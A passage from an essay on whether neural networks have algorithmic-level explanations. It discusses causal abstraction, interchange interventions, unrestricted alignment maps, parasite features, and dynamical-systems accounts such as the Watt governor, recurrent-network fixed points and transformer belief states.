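Geiger, Harding and Icard use the theory to explain what it means to implement an algorithm. On their account, a network does so if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a permitted re-description of the network. The re-description changes the variables without losing information, as a rotation does. The abstraction then groups the new variables and ignores some differences between their values.

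The word "permitted" is important, as another circuit from the same paper shows. In this circuit, D₁ compares the first pair, D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and C copies D₂. Nothing in it compares the second pair. But an investigator can describe it with new variables, letting B₁ equal D₁ and letting B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂. This description loses no information, since D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂, and it turns the circuit into the original one. But it makes interventions more complicated. To set B₁ to 1, the investigator must fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the mechanism of D₂ with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs.

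Whether this circuit compares the second pair therefore depends on which re-descriptions count. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept all invertible ones when the question is only about implementation. They think reluctance to accept this example comes from intuitions about what makes a good explanation. But with no limit on re-descriptions, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. If only rotations are allowed, saying that a network implements an algorithm is a substantial claim that an experiment can refute.

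### Several algorithms at once

A network can implement more than one algorithm, because abstractions differ in how much detail they keep. In the hand-built network, dropping B₂ from the circuit leaves a coarser algorithm that also abstracts the network exactly. It compares the first pair, then gets the answer from B₁, A₃ and A₄ in one step. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so such descriptions can form a chain. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues build a chain for bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The most detailed model has a variable for every comparison, a coarser one keeps only the list after each pass, and the coarsest keeps only the sorted list.

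The algorithms in a chain are compatible because they describe the same network at different levels of detail. The rival circuit that compares the first input with the third is not in the chain, and the network does not implement it. But algorithms that don't belong to a single chain can sometimes fit the same network, and Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that causal abstraction doesn't always pick out a unique algorithm.

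Every chain starts with the network and can end in a model with only an input and an output. These two ends are the easy answers again. So the definition can show that a proposed algorithm correctly describes how the network works, but not that the algorithm is compact or has any steps between input and output.

Abstractions also differ in how closely they fit. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) allow the two sides of the exact-transformation condition to differ, and measure the fit by the largest difference that any permitted intervention produces. They prove that if a constructive translation fits approximately, the simpler model exactly abstracts some altered version of the detailed model. An approximate implementation can therefore be seen as an exact one with some of its mechanisms disturbed. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow other measures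 of fit, such as an average over interventions.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. If the hand-built network receives four numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, it disagrees with the circuit on about 0.7% of inputs, so the circuit fits well on average but fails completely in the worst case. The average is also misleading because randomly drawn numbers are practically never equal. Both pairs therefore practically always differ, and a rule that always answers "same" would agree with the circuit on practically every input.

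When an algorithm fits a network imperfectly, we can usually write a more complicated one that fits exactly by building in the errors. Strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated version, but Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the simpler one may still explain more. If a network treats one unequal pair as equal, it is natural to say that it misrepresents that pair. We can say this only if we describe the network by the simpler algorithm, because the complicated one counts that output as correct. A simple algorithm may also predict better on new inputs.

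This is persuasive when the errors are isolated accidents. But the hand-built network's errors follow a rule, and an exact account of all its answers is hardly longer than the circuit: the network outputs "different" if one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's, and "same" otherwise. This account uses the sizes a and b, which the first hidden layer computes for any input. When every input is 0 or 1, the account reduces to the circuit. On other inputs, the network compares the sizes of two differences, and calling it a sameness checker that sometimes makes mistakes would miss this.

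## The objection that every network implements every algorithm

Lillicrap and Kording think that large trained networks have no compact explanation above their weights. An older argument from the philosophy of mind raises the opposite problem, that networks have too many explanations. If the rules for matching a system to an algorithm are loose enough, every system implements every algorithm, and a neural network has an algorithmic-level explanation only in the trivial sense that a rock does. Causal abstraction does not rule this out by itself, because whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignment maps are allowed.

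### Rocks and walls

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. A rock lying in the sun gets slightly warmer each minute, so it passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle similarly suggested in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it must have the right structure. Both philosophers were arguing against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

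David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that an algorithm specifies more than one sequence of states. It also determines what would have happened if the machine had started in another state or received another input, and Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers saw that this requirement is still too weak for automata without inputs, since an object with a steady clock and a dial with many settings would meet it for every such automaton. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, he therefore treated an automaton's state as a list of values and required the physical system to divide into parts whose causal relations match the relations between those values. For example, nobody can point to one part of a wall that stores the third letter of a document and another that stores the fourth.

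Causal abstraction makes the same demands, so rocks and walls fail its tests. But in a trained network the parts are usually coordinates that an alignment map constructs, and a complicated enough map can construct parts to fit any algorithm. If such maps count, we learn nothing about a network by finding that it compares two pairs of objects, because it would be equally true that it copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that allowing these maps would multiply claims about what a network represents, since they hold that the content of an internal state depends on the algorithm the system implements.

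### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the alignment map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. They make five assumptions:

1. It is possible to number the inputs one after another, as with all finite texts or all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
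3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The proof constructs the map. For example, suppose a task has only four inputs and the algorithm has one intermediate variable, V. By assumption 2, each input produces its own pattern of activations at the chosen layer. If we number these patterns 1 to 4, the map can re-express pattern 1 as the pair (1, 1), pattern 2 as (2, 2), and so on. The first number of each pair stands for V, and the second is the spare. Since the first number identifies the input, it determines the value of V on that input.

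Suppose an investigator runs the network on input 2 and copies in the first number from input 4. The result is (4, 2), a pair that no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations, and because the pair never occurs in a normal run, the map's designer can choose any activations that are still free. The designer works out what the algorithm outputs on input 2 when V has its value from input 4, then chooses activations from which the rest of the network gives that output. Assumption 3 ensures that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many, so the designer never runs out. Once the designer has done this for all 12 mixed pairs, the network passes every interchange intervention.

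The map is now a table of answers that the designer filled in using the algorithm. The table grows quickly, since n inputs and one variable give n² − n mixed pairs, or nearly a trillion for a million inputs. Sutter and colleagues themselves describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem doesn't apply to a network that discards information. The nine-number network that computes exclusive or discards some, because its hidden activations are identical on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no map can recover from them which of the two inputs was on. For the same reason, no map can make that network fit the account on which it outputs the difference between its inputs. Larger networks seem to discard much less. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy assumption 2 when their weights are random and exact.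 They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

### Finding algorithms in random weights

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on examples. Their most flexible maps were reversible neural networks, which run in both directions and so can convert swapped values back into activations. They first tested these maps on the hierarchical-equality task. With rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs of objects and the one that compares only the first pair had both fitted the third hidden layer less well than the other two. With reversible networks, both algorithms fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The algorithm that compares both pairs even scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

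The results for language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to supply the name Juana. The algorithm under test has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for it in four models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task. With reversible networks as maps, the algorithm scored 100% on untrained versions of all four. It also fitted the fully trained versions of the two smaller models, though less well than the untrained versions.

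So the method can find an algorithm in a network that cannot do the task, although the theorem assumes that the network can. After a swap, the later layers only have to be in a state from which they output one name or the other. The map can learn which name each case requires, so a score of 100% then reflects the map's abilities.

As training went on, simpler maps became sufficient. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and a linear map came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own performance. This is fairly good evidence that training changes how the model encodes the variable. A single score could not have shown this, because the most flexible map scored the same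 throughout.

### Two algorithms without a flexible map

Several algorithms can fit one network even when the investigator leaves the activations as they are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One of these networks computed exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried every group of units as a place for each algorithm's variables. Each algorithm achieved perfect interchange-intervention accuracy in more than one place. They also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found many such parts, and each had several valid interpretations of its units as logic gates.

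A network built by hand shows how two algorithms can both fit. Its first hidden layer has three units and its second has two:

u = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  v = max(0, x₂ − x₁)  e = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

p = max(0, u + v + e)  q = max(0, e − u − v)

The output is y = p − q, and the network's answer is "yes" if y is above zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | u | v | e | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
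| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who studies u and v will conclude that the network checks whether only x₁ is on, checks whether only x₂ is on, and answers yes if either is true. Someone who studies p and q will conclude that it checks whether at least one input is on, checks whether both are, and answers yes if only the first is true. Both accounts pass every interchange intervention. For example, if we copy u from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1), then p is 2, q is 0 and y is 2, so the answer changes to yes, as the account based on u and v predicts. If we copy q from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), y falls to 0 and the answer changes to no, as the account based on p and q predicts.

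Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two accounts above are incompatible by this definition, but both are true, because the network does one thing in its first hidden layer and another in its second. An account that lists all five units contains both, so they contradict each other only if someone claims that one of them is the network's only algorithm.

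Interventions can still eliminate many rival accounts. On the four normal inputs, the last step of the account based on p and q could be either "p but not q" or "exactly one of p and q", because q is never on without p. Copying q from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) turns q on without p. This makes y equal to −1, and the network answers no, as "p but not q" predicts, whereas "exactly one of p and q" predicts yes.

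Méloux and colleagues do not require explanations to be unique. They suggest researchers could settle for explanations that support prediction and control, adopt stricter criteria, or check each explanation against several kinds of evidence. Philosophers of science often accept more than one explanation of the same thing, but usually because the explanations serve different purposes or leave out different details. Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the omitted details constant and still found competing explanations.

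### Parasite features

Unlike those rival accounts, some explanations pass the intervention test but are false. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can happen even with linear maps. In English, a subject's gender does not affect whether the verb is singular or plural, and a competent language model should not behave as if it did. But an investigator can find a "variable" in the model that makes gender control the verb's number.

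Suppose one direction in the model's activations records gender, with −4 for "the man" and +4 for "the woman". A second direction, at right angles to the first, controls the verb, which is plural if the value is positive. Both subjects are singular and have the value −1 there. The investigator picks the axis halfway between the two directions and copies the position on that axis from the woman's sentence into the man's. The sentences differ by 8 in gender, and the copy spreads this difference equally over both directions, adding 4 to each. The activations for the man's sentence therefore go from (−4, −1) to (0, 3), and the verb becomes plural. The swap makes the verb depend on gender, although the model itself never connects the two.

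Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They proved that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly, another controls the output, and the inputs within each group are close enough together. A rotation can also produce one, but under stricter conditions, because it has to read and write along the same axis and so cannot amplify the change. If the values for gender in the example were −1 and +1, a swap using a rotation would end at (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural, whereas a general linear map could move the result across the boundary.

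The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations and then applies another linear function to just two of the new coordinates. In Qwen2-1.5B, swapping gender this way multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 Medium, the figure was about 12 for both kinds of map, so rotations may also have found parasite features there. For comparison, swapping a real feature, the grammatical number of the subject, multiplied the odds by about 74 in the best layer of Pythia-1B.

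Investigators are unlikely to believe that gender controls the verb, but the same mistake can produce a believable result. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that language models might do the same. If a model has a variable for the carry, then copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into a run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers using rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of these sums right. Using the slightly more flexible map, researchers found one that worked in at least 96.6% of tests.

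Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave two reasons to think the model does not use it. When they erased the two coordinates from the activations, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. More tellingly, they trained maps to make the same information about carrying change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. These maps also all worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 3 to the answer whenever there is a carry, so the success with 10 is no evidence that the model carries. The model may still have a real carry variable that it encodes non-linearly.

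Parasite features are related to what Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called interpretability illusions in 2024. In these illusions, one direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but is inactive in normal runs. A swap along a diagonal between them activates the second direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that a real feature may also lie partly along directions with no downstream effect, so finding such a direction does not by itself show that an explanation is false. This objection is weaker for parasite features, because both directions may be active when the model runs normally, and the fault is that the map connects two things that are separate in the model.

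### Would linear maps be enough?

Researchers could refuse to count any alignment map that is not linear. This blocks the theorem, whose map depends on assigning arbitrary activations to each mixed pair. It also deals with most of the results for random networks. Sutter and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration with a task that has two natural solutions. For three statements A, B and C, "(A and B) or (B and C)" is always equivalent to "B and (A or C)". They trained one network to encode the intermediate steps of the first formula in its second layer, and another to encode those of the second formula. Then they looked for both algorithms in both networks:

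| Network trained to use | Alignment map | Score for "(A and B) or (B and C)" | Score for "B and (A or C)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |
| B and (A or C) | linear | about 65% | about 100% |
| B and (A or C) | reversible network | about 100% | about 100% |

Here we know which algorithm each network learned, because Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use it. Linear maps identify the algorithm correctly in both cases, but reversible networks never do.

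Restricting alignment maps to linear ones does not rule out parasite features or the rival accounts of exclusive or, which need no alignment map beyond the units themselves. The restriction also needs a justification, because researchers who adopt it would miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly, and some small recurrent networks do encode variables this way. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the scores of these maps follow a model's performance during training, but they admit that they have no argument to support this intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

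### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about implementation are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. An alignment that only memorises should fail on new inputs, and an experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. In their main tests with language models, the data for training and testing the maps shared names but no sentences. When they tested with different names, even complicated maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version, reversible networks still reached 100% and linear maps did reasonably well. The perfect scores on untrained language models therefore seem to have depended on familiar names.

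The algorithm that copies the first object gives a similar result. It had scored only about 50% on the hierarchical-equality network, even with a reversible network as the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, accuracy on those examples was over 99%. When they used 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55%, even on the training examples. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but the trained map could only memorise a small number of examples.

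Generalisation is not a complete defence, though. The score of over 80% on the random network came from new combinations of random objects, so the map must have learned something general about comparing them. A high score on new inputs may therefore mean that the map, rather than the network, has learned the task.

Parasite features also generalise, because the directions they connect are real. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. It is implausible that the model judges sentiment by topic, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map that made the topic of the sentence, food or entertainment, control the judgement. When they tested the map with nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended answer by about 37.

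### Charging for the map

A third reply is to count the alignment map as part of the explanation, so that the total length of a two-part code includes the map as well as the algorithm and the corrections. Sutter and colleagues write that without a limit on the map, there is no principled way to weigh its complexity against its accuracy. Description length is one such way, although the result depends on the language used to write the map. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed counting a probe's length in the same way.

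The small hierarchical-equality network has 16 inputs, three hidden layers of 16 units and two outputs, which makes 800 weights, ignoring biases. A rotation of 16 coordinates can be specified with 120 numbers, so an algorithm with a rotation can be much shorter than the network. A reversible network of the usual design, with the ten layers that Sutter and colleagues used, takes about 5,000 numbers, so an explanation that contains this map is several times longer than the original network's weights. The map in the proof has the same problem, because it has to recover the algorithm's variables from the activations, and the obvious ways to do this are to store a table of all the inputs or to include the network's own weights.

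Parasite features, by contrast, add very little to the length of an explanation. The one for carrying needs two directions in a layer of 4,096 units, or about 8,000 numbers, in a model with 8 billion weights. A penalty on length rules them out only if the explanation also has to account for what the network does in normal runs. A variable that the model uses should shorten the description of its later layers. If the model does addition equally well without a variable, including it only makes the description longer. Researchers can roughly test this by erasing a proposed variable, without measuring any description lengths.

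Length is also no basis for choosing between the two accounts of the hand-built exclusive-or network, because each has two variables and a final step, and neither needs corrections.

### What this means for the existence of an explanation

An algorithm describes how a network works only if it passes interchange interventions under some reasonable map, but the random networks and the parasite features show that passing is not sufficient. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm also has to state which maps were allowed. The claim is much more convincing if the map is simple, the fit extends to unfamiliar inputs, and the network performs worse without the proposed variables.

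None of this is evidence against algorithmic-level explanations. The claim that a network has one is trivial only if any map between the network and the algorithm is allowed. If the map is even modestly restricted, the claim can be false, as it was when linear maps separated the two formulas. When several algorithms pass the stricter tests, the network has more than one true explanation above its arithmetic, and there may be no further fact about which of them is its algorithm.

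## Descriptions in terms of dynamics

A description of a network can be true and shorter than its weights without being an algorithm. Physicists describe a swinging pendulum with an equation for how its angle and speed change, without supposing that it carries out steps. Some philosophers and neuroscientists also describe brains and neural networks as dynamical systems. If they are right, a network could have an explanation above its matrix operations even if it has no algorithm.

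### A unit that remembers

A recurrent unit receives its own previous value along with its input. Take one that follows the rule

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where hₜ is the unit's activation at step t, xₜ is its input, and tanh is a function that turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The unit's state space is the set of all states it can be in, which here is the line from −1 to 1. A network with 100 such units has a state space with 100 dimensions. A trajectory is the path the state follows over time. With no input, a unit that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94 and 0.95, and settles at about 0.96.

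It stays there because 0.96 is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. The other two fixed points are 0 and −0.96. Near 0.96 and −0.96, each step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size, so both are attractors, states that the system approaches from nearby. Near 0, each step roughly doubles a displacement, so the unit soon moves away.

A single input of −3 takes the unit from 0.96 to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.96. An input of −0.5 takes it only to 0.89, and it returns to 0.96. An input has to be stronger than about 1.9 to move a settled unit to the other attractor in one step. So the unit stores the sign of the last strong input, and weak inputs have no lasting effect.

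### The Watt governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the best-known case for such descriptions in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His example was the governor that James Watt used in the eighteenth century to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer program could do this job by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to adjust the steam valve, and adjusting it. Watt's governor does it without a program. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve, which slows the engine.

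One equation describes the arms:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle of the arms, θ′ is its rate of change, θ″ is its acceleration, ω is the speed of the engine, n is the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. A second equation describes how the valve, and therefore the angle, affects the engine's speed.

Van Gelder argued that the program has four features that usually come together: it uses representations, computes with them, follows a fixed order, and has parts with separate tasks. He denied that the governor has any of them. The arms and the engine continuously affect each other, so there is no point where measuring ends and adjusting begins. Yet the two equations describe compactly and correctly how the governor works, at a level far above its molecules. This shows that a system can have a higher-level explanation that is not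 an algorithm. It doesn't show that brains or neural networks are such systems. Van Gelder (1998) presented that as an open empirical question in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*.

The usual objection is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. At a steady speed, the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(ln²ω²), so each speed has its own angle. For example, half-metre arms on a spindle that turns once a second hang at about 60 degrees, and at 1.1 turns a second they hang at about 66. The valve responds to the angle, much as the program would respond to a stored number. Bechtel argues in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that advocates of dynamical models are mistaken if they think they have done without "stand-ins", internal states that stand for something outside the system.

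Van Gelder had pointed out that this relation holds only when the engine runs steadily, because the arms take time to respond to a change. But a thermometer also takes time to respond, and it still measures temperature. His claim that the governor has no separate parts, which Bechtel examines in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, is also doubtful, since the arms and the valve clearly do different jobs. These objections don't affect van Gelder's claim about order. The governor seems to have a representation but no sequence of steps, and an algorithm needs both.

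### Fixed points in trained networks

The governor has only a few variables, whereas a trained recurrent network may have hundreds. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), David Sussillo and Omri Barak showed how to find the important points in such a large state space. They hold the input constant and use gradient descent from many starting states to look for nearby states that the network's update rule leaves unchanged, or nearly so. Near each of these fixed points, a linear approximation of the network shows which displacements grow, shrink or persist.

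One of their networks had to store three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually 0 but occasionally +1 or −1, and each output had to match the last nonzero value of its input. The network stored each of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations as a stable fixed point, and these points formed the corners of a cube in the three main directions of the network's activity.

Three separate copies of the unit above would also form a cube. Each copy has three fixed points, so together they have 27. Eight are the stable corners. The other 19 are the midpoints of the 12 edges, with one unstable direction each, the centres of the 6 faces, with two each, and the centre of the cube, with three. In the trained network, each memory is spread over many units, so the cube is much harder to see in the weights.

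Valerio Mante, Sussillo and colleagues applied the method to decisions in 2013. They trained monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. They trained a recurrent network on the same task. For each cue, the network had a line attractor, which is a row of stable states, and its position along the row recorded the evidence so far. Evidence about both motion and colour moved the network's state, but the effect of the irrelevant evidence died away.

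In a simplified example, motion evidence pushes the network's state by (1, 1) and colour evidence pushes it by (1, −1). After any push (a, b), the state relaxes back to the line. If one cue makes it return to a point (a + b)/2 further along, motion moves it by 1 and colour by 0. If the other cue makes that distance (a − b)/2, only colour moves the state along the line. The network therefore doesn't have to block irrelevant evidence at the input. Recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex fitted this account, because the irrelevant evidence was present there too.

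Saurabh Vyas and colleagues reviewed this approach in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (2020). In their account of movement, preparing to reach for something puts the motor cortex in a suitable starting state, and its dynamics then generate the activity that drives the muscles. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining cognition. The "Sherringtonian" view explains it by connections between particular neurons, and the "Hopfieldian" view by movement within, and transformations between, spaces of population activity. They favour the Hopfieldian view. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), this view also inspired representation engineering, in which researchers find and edit a language model's representations of concepts without first tracing its circuits.

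### When the dynamics are also an algorithm

The cube of stable states is a finite-state machine. Its state is three bits, and it overwrites a bit whenever a nonzero value arrives on the matching input. This description has representations and steps, so it is an algorithm by ordinary standards.

The two-state description can also be slightly wrong in a way that the dynamics explain. In the single unit above, one input of −1.5 is too weak to change the memory, but two in a row take the unit from 0.96 to 0.39 and then to −0.61, and it settles at −0.96. If at least two steps without input separate them, the unit recovers and keeps its memory. A two-state machine that ignores weak inputs cannot account for this difference. The error is part of that description's residual, and removing it requires tracking the unit's exact position between its attractors.

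A line attractor is an analogue integrator, which adds each new piece of evidence to a running total. This too is an algorithm, provided that its variable can take any value in a range. In practice the line is usually approximate. For example, if the total leaks by 1% at each step, the network loses about 26% of a piece of evidence after 30 steps.

Other networks are harder to classify. When a network produces a sine wave, its state moves around a loop in state space. Calling this an algorithm whose only step is "rotate the state by a fixed angle" would merely restate the equation of motion. Dynamics seem to count as an algorithm when positions in state space represent quantities in the task and the equation of motion gives a rule for updating them. Dynamics that don't meet these conditions may still provide a higher-level explanation that is simpler than the full list of matrix operations.

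### What different networks have in common

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such descriptions carry over from one network to another. The study used 2,880 networks per task, with 30 random seeds for each combination of four recurrent network designs, two nonlinearities, three sizes and four settings of a penalty on large weights. The tasks were the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, and adding up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other.

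The geometry of the activity differed between designs and between nonlinearities. By a standard similarity measure, some trained networks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained ones with a different nonlinearity. The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where its activity went. The resulting maps were very similar across designs and nonlinearities.

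This is good evidence that the task largely determines the dynamics, but it has two weaknesses. The comparison required networks with the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the rest, which were fewer than 10% of the networks. And when the task was to add up a signal, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinearity, and the simplest design stored its total along a single direction while the more complicated ones spread it over many.

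Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on a set of related tasks and found that a single network can reuse "dynamical motifs", such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, across several tasks. Tasks that required remembering a direction, for example, used the same ring of stable states. In networks whose units could not have negative activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and disabling a cluster harmed only the tasks that needed its motif. This reuse makes the explanation more compact, because each motif has to be described only once.

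### Description or explanation

Some philosophers deny that dynamics explain anything by themselves. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism that produces it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations among those parts. One of their examples is an equation for finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in alternation switch to mirror-image movement when they speed up. The equation predicts this switch accurately, but Kaplan and Craver hold that it only describes what needs explaining.

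Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argue that a dynamical model can explain behaviour by showing that it follows from general principles and a starting state, and by predicting what would happen under other conditions. They add that in some systems the parts affect one another so strongly that separating them would misrepresent how the system works. Zednik (2011) describes the wider debate as one between explanation by mechanisms and explanation by laws. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that models with no component parts, including some models of object recognition, can still meet the standards for good explanations.

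Kaplan and Craver are right that a description can fit a system's behaviour without explaining it, as the sum and difference accounts of exclusive or showed. But their demand is easier to meet in an artificial network than in a pair of fingers. Each coordinate in state space is a specific combination of units, so researchers can change it and observe the effect, as they do in tests of causal abstraction. A description of the dynamics is then a claim about causes inside the network, even if no single unit corresponds to a variable.

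Matching dynamics can still come from different mechanisms. Replace the unit above with two units that inhibit each other:

aₜ = tanh(−2bₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

bₜ = tanh(−2aₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

If a starts at 0.1 and b at −0.1, a goes through exactly the same values as the original unit, even though neither a nor b feeds back into itself. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit from the lobster's stomach and found that there, too, very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm.

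For a mechanist, this means the dynamics leave something out. That is less of a problem for an algorithmic-level explanation, which is supposed to cover different implementations of the same process, but the differences may sometimes matter there too. In the decision task, for example, a network could let in only the relevant evidence, or let in both kinds and discard the irrelevant kind later. The position along the line could be the same either way, but many people would call these two different methods.

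### Belief states in transformers

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, and each position can use information from earlier ones, whereas a recurrent network updates a state at each step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, nevertheless predicted that a transformer's activations would track an ideal observer's changing beliefs.

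Their training data came from hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between a few hidden states and print a token at each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random 0 or 1. An observer who doesn't know where the pattern starts gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. If the first token is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random token, which is 1 only half the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the next token is the random one with probability ⅔ and the fixed 0 with probability ⅓. If the second token is also 1, it must be the random one, so the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

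These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. With η as the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ as a table of the chances of printing token x while moving between each pair of states, the rule for updating is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

A belief about three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the points that an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on tokens from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 activations to the triangle. The mapped points formed the fractal, which became clearer as training went on. When they shuffled the pairing between texts and beliefs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

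A second process repeatedly generated two random bits followed by their exclusive or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Distances between the transformer's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So the network kept information about the future beyond the next token. The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers.

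They said they had found a representation but had not tested whether the network uses it to update beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed in *Pretty Linear Liars* why that test matters. In the same Mess3 transformer, a linear map fitted in the ordinary way recovered the triangle almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. Over 90% of the map's weight was on one direction in which the activations hardly vary. A map fitted with a penalty on large weights recovered the triangle less accurately, but steering with it changed the network's predictions mostly as the theory implies.

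So the network does use something equivalent to the belief state. But Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, and in Mess3 the belief state and the next-token probabilities can each be calculated from the other. Their test therefore could not distinguish a network that uses the belief state from one that has only computed the next-token probabilities.

### From beliefs to an algorithm

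*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that produce the representation. The ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time. An attention head, the component that moves information between positions, instead handles all positions at once by adding up weighted contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out a version of the update that fits this constraint. It starts from the observer's belief before seeing any tokens and adds, for each token, the correction that token would justify on its own.

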